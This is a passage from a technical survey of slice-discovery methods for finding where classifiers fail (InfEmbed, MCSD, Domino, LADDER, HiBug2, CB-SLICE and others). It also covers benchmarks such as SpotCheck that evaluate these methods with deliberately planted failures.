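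PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster of 10 images with 9 errors scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while a cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16 and comes first. This ranking favours failures that affect many inputs. A reviewer who cares more about rare but severe failures would need a different score.

### Influence embeddings

Two images can look alike and still be misclassified for different reasons. Unlike the other papers, *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a slice as coherent if its errors have the same cause in the training data.

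Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if developers removed a training example $z'$ and trained the model again. The estimate is

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient, a list of how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradients change. Two test examples count as having the same cause if every training example influences them in about the same way.

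Comparing test examples directly by how each training example influences them would require one number per training example, possibly millions. InfEmbed instead compresses each example's gradient into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings gives the estimated influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then runs k-means on the embeddings of the test examples. In a variant called InfEmbed-Rule, the user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and the algorithm keeps splitting the data until it finds slices that meet both limits or the groups become too small.

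Wang and colleagues explain what the method groups together by looking at the last layer alone. There, and leaving the Hessian aside, the similarity between two examples is

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \times x^{\top}x',$$

where $y$ is the true label written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $p$ is the list of the model's confidences, and $x$ is the embedding. Take a dog that a two-class model calls a cat with confidence 0.9. Its difference $y - p$ is (0.9, −0.9). For another dog with the same mistake, the first factor is 1.62. For a dog that the model recognises with confidence 0.9, it is only 0.18, and for a cat that the model calls a dog with confidence 0.9, it is −1.62. InfEmbed therefore brings together similar-looking examples with the same kind of error, without a setting like Domino's $\gamma$.

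On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues looked for slices of at least 25 images on which the model's accuracy was 40% or less. They found 25 such slices, containing a total of 954 images. One consisted mainly of sidewinders misclassified as horned vipers. Another combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, a grouping few people would have thought of. To explain it, the team looked up the slice's "opponents", the training examples that most increased its loss. All the opponents they show contain a clock hand, which is thin and somewhat like a snake. The algorithm supplies only the training images, so a person still has to work out which feature matters.

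A test on news articles shows a weakness of separating errors so sharply. The model sorted 7,600 articles into four topics and made 475 errors. InfEmbed found nine slices on which the model's accuracy was 10% or less. Together they held 452 articles, of which the model got 3% right, and they contained more than 90% of all its errors. One slice consisted of 45 business stories that the model had labeled as world news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model does this to any text that names a country. But correctly classified business stories that name a country would tend to fall into other clusters, because their $y - p$ is different. The 0% accuracy on the slice therefore doesn't estimate how well the model does on such stories in general. Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people shows the same problem.

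Another of the nine slices held 139 articles that the model had classified as business news but that were mostly labelled "science and technology". They were about companies such as Google and Intel, and the labels themselves may be wrong.

### Manifold compactness

The methods so far group nearby examples as an indirect way to achieve coherence. Yu and colleagues (AAAI-26) include a measure of coherence in the search itself.

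They start from a graph that links each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = 10$. Set $q_{ij} = 1$ if example $j$ is among the neighbours of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,\,j \in S} q_{ij},$$

the average number of an example's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. The highest possible score is 10, while a random 5% of the data would score about 0.5. The word "manifold" refers to the idea that real images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of embeddings. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and links between near neighbours follow the surface.

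Yu and colleagues checked the measure on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes. A narrower group, such as blond men, should be more coherent than a broader one that contains it, such as all blond people. Compactness was higher for the narrower group in every such comparison. The variance of the embeddings, a more familiar measure of spread, should be lower for the narrower group but was sometimes higher. It was 36.2 for blond people and 39.6 for blond men.

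The search method, MCSD, gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

The first sum is larger when the chosen examples have high loss, the second is larger when they are neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The slice can contain at most a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples. After solving the problem with standard optimisation software, MCSD returns the examples with the largest weights. To find another slice, it removes the first one from the data and runs again.

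On CelebA, Yu and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair. It correctly classified 76.4% of the blond people but only 33.8% of those in the slice that MCSD returned, and the sampled images from that slice all showed men. Among people without blond hair, the slice consisted of women in vintage-looking photographs. CelebA has no label for that style, so a search of its attributes could not have found it.

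MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works on tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it found that a model for detecting pedestrians and traffic lights did worse at night. On the pedestrian slice, average precision, a score that both missed objects and false alarms lower, was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall.

The team also tested whether such findings can improve a model. They added photographs of blond men and the images from the vintage slice to the CelebA training data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4%.

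### What each method needs

All six methods need labelled held-out data, and none can find a failure that those data do not contain. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | Source of the embedding | Other inputs | Main choices left to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlight | The classifier's last hidden layer | Losses | Minimum size $S$ |
| Domino | A separate image–text model | Labels and predictions | $\gamma$, number of clusters |
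| GEORGE | The classifier's last hidden layer | Labels | Few; the algorithm sets the number of clusters |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's last hidden layer | Labels and confidences | Weight $w$ on confidence |
| InfEmbed | The classifier's gradients | Labels and training data | Number of clusters, or limits on accuracy and size |
| MCSD | A separate pretrained model | Losses | Size $\alpha$, balance $\lambda$, neighbours $k$ |

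Domino can be used by someone who can only send inputs to a commercial model and read its answers. MCSD also needs the model's confidence in the correct class, from which the user can calculate the loss. Spotlight, GEORGE and PlaneSpot require access to the model's internal activations. InfEmbed needs the weights and the training data as well.

The source of the embedding also affects which slices a method can find. d'Eon and colleagues describe a model that uses only the background to distinguish land birds from water birds. Its embeddings would mostly describe backgrounds, so a search through them could hardly separate the two types of bird. Embeddings from a separate model such as CLIP would probably preserve the difference. But CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures and represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train their own version on 89,651 pairs of X-rays and reports.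 A separate model's embeddings may also omit a feature that the classifier relies on, such as a faint trace left by the scanner.

### Running time

Computing time is seldom an obstacle. Yu and colleagues timed four of the methods on the CelebA validation images.

| | 3,056 images (blond) | 16,811 images (not blond) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 1.3 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| PlaneSpot | 7.1 seconds | 45.3 seconds |
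| Spotlight | 16.8 seconds | 93.0 seconds |
| MCSD | 39.1 seconds | 171.0 seconds |

d'Eon and colleagues report less than a minute per spotlight on a single graphics processor, and Spotlight's running time grows in proportion to the amount of data. GEORGE's clustering grows faster than that, which limits its use on large datasets.

InfEmbed requires the most computation because it uses the Hessian. For the ImageNet model, Wang and colleagues used only the final layers, which have 8.9 million weights, but the full Hessian for those would still have about 79 trillion entries. They avoided building it by using an approximation that takes 500 steps, each requiring about as much computation as a few passes through the network on a sample of the training data. The clustering afterwards takes almost no time.

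### Settings without an automatic answer

Choosing the region size is harder. Yu and colleagues tried several sizes for the slice of blond people in CelebA. The last column of the table gives the compactness of a random slice of the same size.

| Slice size $\alpha$ | Accuracy on the slice | Compactness | Random slice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19.2% | 3.31 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 33.8% | 8.09 | 0.5 |
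| 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 | 1 |
| 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 | 3 |

The same model on the same data thus has a slice with 19% or 68% accuracy, depending on the slice size the user picks. Compactness can't determine the right size, because larger slices score higher by chance alone. Yu and colleagues chose 5% for datasets of fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones, based on experience. d'Eon and colleagues argue that no formula can set the size, because nobody can calculate whether a group of images has a meaningful theme. They recommend trying several sizes and looking at the results.

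The balance $\lambda$ poses the same problem. Increasing it from 0.8 to 2 raised accuracy on the blond slice from 18.1% to 33.8% and compactness from 3.71 to 8.09. Yu and colleagues partly solve this by running the search on half of the validation data and measuring the result on the other half. They then choose the $\lambda$ with the highest compactness among those for which accuracy is at least 15 points below average, though the 15-point threshold is also a matter of choice.

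GEORGE and PlaneSpot set the number of clusters automatically, but their formulas measure only how well the clusters fit the embeddings, so a person may not recognise a theme in each cluster. Sohoni and colleagues observed that when there are too many clusters, some are spurious, and accuracy on the worst one becomes unstable and too pessimistic.

Some newer methods try to depend less on such choices. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that sorting examples into those inside a slice and those outside makes the result sensitive to noise. It instead scores how strongly each example matches a hypothesis about what causes errors, then checks whether errors become steadily more common as the match gets stronger.

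*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those predictions to choose a class. It switches each concept on and off to see which ones affect the wrong answers most, then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. Each slice therefore comes with a list of concepts that the model used to choose a class. The method needs a model with a suitable list of concepts, so it cannot examine an ordinary classifier. It also clusters only the errors, so the user still has to check how often the model succeeds on similar inputs.

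A person can also help group the examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on language models that detect toxic comments. The algorithm chooses one example at a time, and a person says whether it belongs to the slice. These answers define the slice directly, so its theme no longer depends entirely on distances between embeddings, but someone has to suspect a pattern before this process can begin.

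## Methods that put a weak region into words

A search algorithm returns a group of images on which a classifier does badly. Turning that group into a failure condition requires a description, such as "women wearing hats", that people can apply to images that were not in the search. A tester can check the description by measuring the classifier's accuracy on every image that fits it.

Spotlight's developers looked at the images and described the weak regions themselves. Other methods generate the descriptions automatically, and *HIBUG2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) groups these methods by the order of their steps. "Slice-then-tag" methods find a weak region and then describe it. "Tag-then-slice" methods label every image with named attributes and then look for attributes associated with errors.

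### Describing a region after finding it

Most automatic descriptions rely on a joint image–text embedding, usually CLIP's. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that output vectors with the same number of entries. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector for its own caption and further from those for other captions, so a program can compare any picture with any phrase. If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the dot product of two vectors measures how close they are, and it reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

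The obvious way to describe a cluster is to average its image embeddings and pick the closest phrase. But for a cluster of dogs in snow, that phrase may simply be "dog", which applies to the whole class. Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. Eyuboglu and colleagues choose the phrase whose embedding $t$ gives the highest value of

$$t^{\top}\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}\right).$$

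Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for "dog" and one for "snow". The cluster's average is (0.8, 0.5) and the average for all dogs is (0.8, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "dog" scores 0.8 and "snow" 0.5. Subtracting the average for all dogs from the cluster's average gives (0, 0.4), so "dog" scores 0 and "snow" 0.4.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino's descriptions on weak slices that they had set up in ordinary photographs, so they knew the correct names. Choosing from thousands of phrases, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of slices with a spurious cue and 39.0% of slices with wrong labels. It ranked the name in the top ten for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7%, respectively. This is far better than chance, but the first phrase was wrong about 60% of the time. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell when, unless the phrase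 is obviously wrong, like "a photo of skiing at sandal", which Chen and colleagues quote as an example of what such methods produce.

A phrase can also describe a cluster accurately without identifying the cause of the errors. Domino's subtraction shows how a cluster differs from the rest of its class, but that difference may be unrelated to the model's mistakes. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, instead compare wrong predictions with right ones. For each class, they embed held-out images with CLIP and fit a linear support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. The direction $w$, perpendicular to this boundary, points towards images the model is more likely to classify correctly.

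To turn the direction into words, the method starts from a general caption $r$, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific captions $c$, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Each specific caption receives the score

$$w^{\top}\,\frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r\rVert},$$

which measures whether the added detail points towards easy or hard images. The captions with the lowest scores describe the failure.

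Jain and colleagues first tested this on known failures. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA photographs chosen so that most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the boundary marked as likely errors. In another test, they made one subclass rare in each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. The caption for the rare subclass was ranked hardest in 80% of the classes. Each class had only five candidate captions, so random choice would have been right 20% of the time.

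The method also suggested failures that nobody had set up. On ImageNet, it found that recognition of tench, a fish, depended on whether a person was holding it, which fits the earlier report of models that identify a fish by the fisherman's fingers. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, the hardest cats to classify were white cats on grass. No labels existed for such cats, so the team measured accuracy on the images that CLIP placed closest to the caption, and accuracy was lower. This check includes images that were classified correctly, but its reliability depends on how well CLIP finds white cats on grass.

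For chest X-rays, the researchers described the weak region themselves. In patients without fluid around the lungs, the images that the boundary marked as hardest looked blurred and dim. They suspected that the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, as it does when staff image patients too ill to stand. The dataset records the beam's direction, and the published figures imply an error rate of about 18% for front-to-back images and 9% for the others.

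The boundary gives only one direction per class. If a model fails on both white cats and cats in the dark, the direction may capture only the more prominent failure or mix the two. As with Domino, the method can only choose captions that somebody has put on the list.

### Starting from attributes

If the list of words limits the result anyway, a tester may as well start with that list. This is difficult because most image datasets don't record attributes such as background or clothing.

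In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) introduced Barlow, a method that takes the attributes from a second neural network. This network is a robust model, trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, because people can interpret its features more easily than those of an ordinary network. Each feature is one number in the robust model's embedding. To interpret a feature, a person looks at the images where its value is highest, heatmaps of the areas that affect it, and copies of the images altered to raise it further.

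For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested model fails. It then fits a decision tree, in which each step checks whether a feature is above some value. The tree has at most three levels so that a person can read each path as a rule.

For purses, the chosen feature seemed to respond to buckles. The model misclassified 31% of all purses but 42% of those with a low value for this feature, and those purses accounted for 64% of its errors in the class. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training images because each class has 1,300 of them and only 50 validation images. Error rates may be higher on purses the model was not trained on.

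The buckle feature belongs to the robust model, so the result shows that errors are more common on purses without buckles, not that the tested model relies on buckles. Purses without buckles might also be softer or smaller, and those differences could explain the errors. A person must also name the feature correctly. Singla and colleagues tested how well people understood the features in separate studies with crowdworkers and engineers.

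HiBug2 starts by prompting a GPT model that can read images to list attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. To find attributes that vary within the dataset, it also prompts the model to describe how the two images in a pair differ. The model then gives every image a tag for each attribute, such as "object color: white".

Next, a program goes through combinations of tags, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. Adding a tag can only make a slice smaller, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every longer combination that contains it. This and other shortcuts made the search for combinations of four attributes about 510 times as fast as trying them all. Finally, the program removes any slice on which the tested model does better than it does on the slice with one tag fewer.

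Chen and colleagues tested three classifiers on five kinds of ImageNet bear, including teddy bears, with 850 images of each kind. They counted the combinations of three tags on which accuracy was at least 20 points below the overall figure, and found 1,086 for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another image–text model. ResNet18 tended to mistake white teddy bears that weren't holding anything for polar bears. BLIP often called black bears sloth bears when something man-made, such as a zoo fence, was in the picture.

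These counts greatly overstate the number of separate problems. Many of the slices share tags, and when the team retrained ResNet18 on white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy also rose on slices that shared one of those tags. Small slices can also look weak by chance. In about 5% of random groups of ten images, a model with 78% accuracy, about what ResNet18 scored, would get five or fewer right, which is low enough to meet the 20-point threshold.

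Named attributes can also be used to guess at failures that don't appear in the data. HiBug2 replaces one tag in a weak slice with a similar one, or asks the GPT model which combinations of tags are likely to be hard. ResNet18's accuracy was 7.6% lower than its overall accuracy on slices made by replacing a tag and 18.4% lower on slices suggested by the GPT model.

### Hypotheses from a language model

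Separate tags can't easily express how objects in an image are related, such as whether a red box is to the left of a yellow one. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences instead. Within a class, it averages the classifier's embeddings of correctly classified images, subtracts the average for misclassified images, and maps the difference into a joint image–text embedding space. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 closest sentences from captions or radiology reports. These sentences should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.

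A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the sentences without any images and proposes hypotheses. In detecting collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, so the model hypothesized that the classifier does worse on images without them. The language model also writes several test sentences for each hypothesis. LADDER selects the images that match these sentences poorly and checks whether their error rate exceeds the rate for the class by at least 10%. In a test with coloured boxes, the language model identified from captions that the classifier relied on the yellow box being to the left of the red one.

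Ghosh and colleagues used six datasets, three of ordinary photographs and three of medical images, and more than 200 classifiers. They measured success with Precision@10, which is the share of the ten images a method ranks as most typical of a slice that belong to the true slice. On the medical images, LADDER scored about 50% higher than Domino and FACTS, a related clustering method. LADDER can also use patient records and the technical headers of image files, so it can find causes that no caption mentions, as long as some text reflects them.

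*GH-ESD* applies a similar approach to models that locate objects, where a failure may depend on what is next to or in front of the object. A language model lists likely difficulties, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and other hypotheses come from descriptions of the dataset's images. A vision-language model supplies the match scores. Such a model can report things that aren't in the picture. GH-ESD checks that errors rise with the score, which also guards against these false matches. The team built a benchmark from more than 12,000 photographs. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure for it, and annotators marked the examples. GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method.

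### Collecting every example of a concept

A hypothesis often starts with a few errors that someone has noticed. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that marks several harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. To find out whether this is a general weakness, the developer needs all the comments about Muslims in the data, including those the classifier handled correctly, for the same reason as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

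Developers usually collect examples for a slice with a simple program, such as a search for "muslim" or "islam" to find comments about Muslims. This search misses comments that refer to Muslims indirectly. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular text projects on a platform for evaluating models and found 17 kinds of criteria for slices, nearly all based on existing labels or simple rules such as text length. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns the concept into a question, adds a few answered examples, and has a language model answer the question for every text in the dataset. The user can check the question's wording, or pay for a larger model to get more accurate answers.

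The slice then consists of the inputs that the language model labels as matching the concept. One comment that SemSlicer returned for "Muslim" criticises Turkey's ruling party without mentioning religion. Whether it belongs in the slice is debatable, and if there are many like it, the accuracy is measured on comments about Muslim-majority countries as well as comments about Muslims.

### When the tags are wrong

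Chen and colleagues argue that occasional wrong tags hardly matter, because a few misplaced images do not change a slice's average. This is reasonable when the attribute is common and the tags are accurate, but not when the attribute is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images show a hat, and a tagger is right on 95% of the images with a hat and 95% of those without. It correctly tags 190 images as "hat", but also wrongly tags 490 of the 9,800 images without one. Only 28% of the images in the "hat" slice then show a hat, so a serious weakness on hats would barely show in the slice's average.

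In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this. They start from an operational design domain, which is a safety engineer's list of the conditions in which a system must work. They use CLIP to tag each image with the listed attributes, then use SliceLine, a search method for tables, to look for combinations of attributes on which the model performs poorly.

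Let $p$ be the share of images tagged "hat" that really show one, and $q$ the share of images tagged "no hat" that really show none. If the tested model's error rate is $e_S$ with a hat and $e_{\neg S}$ without, the error rates in the two tagged groups are

$$e_C = p\,e_S + (1-p)\,e_{\neg S}, \qquad e_{\neg C} = (1-q)\,e_S + q\,e_{\neg S}.$$

Solving these for the true error rate on hats gives

$$e_S = \frac{q\,e_C - (1-p)\,e_{\neg C}}{p+q-1}.$$

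For example, if $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.98$, and the tagged groups have error rates of 32% and 5.9%, the true error rate on hats is 50%. The team estimates $p$ and $q$ by checking only 60 images for each tag, so an estimate of 0.6 for $p$ could easily be off by 0.06, which would change the corrected error rate to 46% or 55%.

When $p + q$ is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information and the formula divides by nearly zero, so the method discards the attribute. The formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. Dim light, for instance, could cause both to fail on the same images.

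The method was tested on all 202,599 CelebA photographs, using a model that should recognise each one as showing a person. The model was right on 94.4% of them, but it often classified people in hats as "artifact", probably because of the hat. CelebA has labels for hats, so the method's estimated error rates could be compared with the true ones.

| Slice | Error rate from the tags | Corrected error rate | True error rate |
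| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, woman | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

CLIP tagged 7,393 images as women in hats, but only 2,947 such images exist, so at least 60% of those tags were wrong. Across the method's seven top-ranked slices, the uncorrected error rates were always too low, by 16 points on average. The corrected rates were off by about 10 points and usually too high, and Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimating the error safer than underestimating it.

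Wrong tags can also make a classifier appear to have a weakness it does not have. Without the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin. CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin, and the check on $p + q$ removed this slice.

The team then applied the method to pedestrians in three driving and railway datasets, which lack a full set of true labels. For a detector on the driving dataset BDD100k, the worst of the five slices the method reported had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. In BDD100k and the street scenes of Cityscapes, the weak slices often involved hidden pedestrians, skin colour and clothing colour. The railway model's main weakness involved age, but this finding is less certain because only 42% of the people tagged "young" in a sample of the railway images were actually young.

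### Using the model's own concepts

In all of these methods, the words come from outside the tested model, so they may not match what it relies on. CB-SLICE avoids this problem because it examines concept bottleneck models, which choose a class from named concepts alone. In an example from Konforti and colleagues, such a model had to tell land birds from water birds. One weak slice consisted of land birds that the model classified as water birds after wrongly predicting the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, which suggests that the watery backgrounds were not the main cause of the errors, though someone looking at the images might have blamed them.

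Sometimes the model predicts every relevant concept correctly but still chooses the wrong class. This usually means that combination of concepts was rare in training. In CelebA, for example, blond men without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the photographs of men, while blond women without a big nose made up about 22% of the photographs of women.

The team tested CB-SLICE on the bird images, CelebA, photographs of cats and dogs (MetaShift), and pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. Each dataset had two known weak slices. The table gives Precision@10 for one of the two training methods.

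| Method | Birds | CelebA | Cats and dogs | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The test favours CB-SLICE because the concept lists covered the attributes behind the known failures. For example, the researchers added the background to the bird concepts and the colour red to the digit concepts. The method may do much worse if a concept is missing or badly labelled.

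Konforti and colleagues also compared the explanations. Domino described a slice of misclassified women in CelebA as "man", and Bias-to-Text, which extracts keywords from captions, described it as "native". A developer who acted on either word would collect the wrong images.

### Readable lists and regions without names

A slice defined by listed attributes already has a description in words, but the search can't find a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from the list. The CelebA search with hats used nine attributes, including age, beard and glasses. It could not have found the women in vintage-looking photographs that Yu and colleagues discovered by searching the embeddings. Language models can write longer lists, but these may also leave out properties that people seldom mention.

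Searching without a list can find such things, but the result may be hard to name. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino, Spotlight and the method of Jain and colleagues on the same CelebA task. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the model's errors, which is probably too many to share one cause, and its descriptions were too general to help. The method of Jain and colleagues produced a caption about hats, but not the combinations that made the weakness worst. The researchers compared sample images from the three top slices with the rest of the data and still found it hard to say what distinguished any of them.

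They also measured the overlap between each top slice and the five worst combinations of listed attributes, as the number of images in both divided by the number in either. The highest value was 0.32, for Spotlight. This comparison favours methods that use the list, since a real weakness outside the list would count as a miss. But nobody could confirm that the other slices were such weaknesses without first finding a description for them.

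## Experiments with deliberately planted failures

Nobody knows how many weak slices an ordinary classifier has, so nobody can tell how many a search missed. Researchers therefore plant a failure by choosing a slice and creating a classifier that does badly on it. They run the search without revealing which examples belong to the slice, then compare the groups it returns with the slice.

The most common score is precision-at-10, the measure from the LADDER and CB-SLICE experiments. If $T_j$ is the ten highest-ranked members of group $j$ and $S^*$ is the planted slice, the score is

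$$\text{precision-at-10} = \max_j \frac{|T_j \cap S^*|}{10}.$$

If seven of the best group's top ten examples come from the planted slice, the search scores 0.7. The score does not count the other groups or any example below tenth place, so a search is not penalized for returning twenty meaningless groups alongside a good one, or for finding only part of the slice. Plumb and colleagues point to a published example in which the planted slice was people wearing glasses and Domino returned men wearing glasses. A user could wrongly conclude that the classifier had a gender bias.

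### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and at least one known weak slice. The data came from CelebA, ImageNet, a hospital's chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity (EEG). The team planted failures by altering the data in three ways:

- For rare slices, they removed examples of a subclass until it made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
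- For correlated slices, they removed examples until some other attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the label and so became a spurious cue.
- For mislabelled slices, they gave wrong labels to 1% to 30% of a subclass.

They kept a setting only if the classifier's accuracy was at least ten points lower on the slice than elsewhere.

| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
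| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. Correlated slices make up 57% of the settings, so the overall figure depends heavily on them.

A trained classifier may also have weak slices that nobody planted. If a search returns one of those, the benchmark counts it as a miss even though the failure is real. To avoid this, the team added 1,603 settings with simulated classifiers. A program draws the predictions at random so that each has about a 40% chance of being right inside the slice and 75% outside it (80% for the medical data). The errors outside the slice then have no pattern to find. Scores were often higher in these settings, partly for that reason and partly because the planted gap was larger.

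The team also compared Domino's clustering with earlier methods, giving all of them the same image–text embeddings. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, Domino's mean precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method.

On correlated slices, however, it did worse than a much simpler method that uses no embeddings and groups examples by confusion matrix, that is, by their true label and the model's prediction. In a two-class problem this gives four groups, two of which are the misses and the false alarms.

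An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and a model misses 5% of those patients and 60% of the other 200. It misses 40 patients with a drain and 120 without, so 75% of its misses are in the weak slice, the patients without a drain. Ten misses picked at random would score about 0.75. In a second invented example, only 20 of 1,000 dogs are in the dark, and a model misses half of those and 10% of the rest. Only 10 of its 108 misses are dogs in the dark, so random picks would score about 0.09.

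The confusion matrix gets its score without identifying what the missed cases it returns have in common. Its user still has to notice that the drains are absent, as the radiologist did in the original audit. A high precision-at-10 on a correlated slice is therefore weak evidence that a search would save the user that work.

### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues wanted to count false alarms as well as misses, which requires a complete list of a classifier's weak slices. Nobody can compile one for photographs, so their benchmark, SpotCheck, uses computer-generated images. Each image has a plain or speckled background and some combination of squares, rectangles, circles and text in different sizes, colours and textures. They train a ResNet-18 to detect whether an image contains a square.

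The images in each planted slice share a combination of five to seven features, such as striped squares with orange text on a speckled background. Every training image in the slice has the wrong label, while all the test labels are correct. The resulting classifiers were correct on about 99% of images outside the planted slices and almost none inside them, so any other weak slices could cover only a small share of the images.

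The team used wrong labels to plant failures because gentler methods often didn't work. Flipping half of a slice's labels planted all the intended failures in 36 of 50 trial configurations, and flipping 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, presumably because the network could learn what a square looks like from the other drawings.

SpotCheck scores whole groups rather than just their top ten members. A returned group matches a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's members come from that slice. The search has found a slice if the groups that match it together contain at least 80% of the slice's members. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the search finds. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no planted slice.

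A classifier might have two planted slices, A with 100 images and B with 40, and a search might return three groups that share no images.

| Returned group | Images | From A | From B | From neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 24 | 16 |

Groups 1 and 2 belong to A and together contain 85 of its 100 images, so the search has found A. Only 60% of group 3 comes from B, so group 3 is a false discovery and the search has missed B. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

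Each of the 100 classifiers in the main experiment had one to three planted slices, and each search could return up to ten groups. The team repeated the experiment on photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for the objects in each picture. The task was to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. In a smaller experiment, the team planted failures on single kinds of bird, using photographs from another collection, OpenImages.

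| Method | Drawings: false discovery rate | Drawings: discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Performance fell more from the drawings to the COCO photographs than the scores show, because the team lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% for COCO. Under the lower thresholds, group 3 in the example would have counted as a discovery of B. Even with them, the best method missed more than half of the planted slices in COCO. The OpenImages scores are higher, but a search there had to return only 30% of a slice, and none of the slices was a combination of objects.

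The low false discovery rates also call for caution, because they exclude every classifier for which a search found none of the planted slices. The team had no natural way to decide how many of the returned groups to count in those cases, but a user whose search failed completely would see only meaningless groups. For photographs, the team could not calculate a false discovery rate, because a group that matched no planted slice might have been a natural failure.

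### Several failures, narrow failures and merged groups

Domino's benchmark mostly tests classifiers with a single planted failure, which is the easier case. In SpotCheck, every method's discovery rate fell as the number of planted slices rose from one to three, and false discoveries became more common. Earlier work that Plumb and colleagues cite found that a repair aimed at a single weak slice often makes the model worse on others, so missing one of several failures can be harmful.

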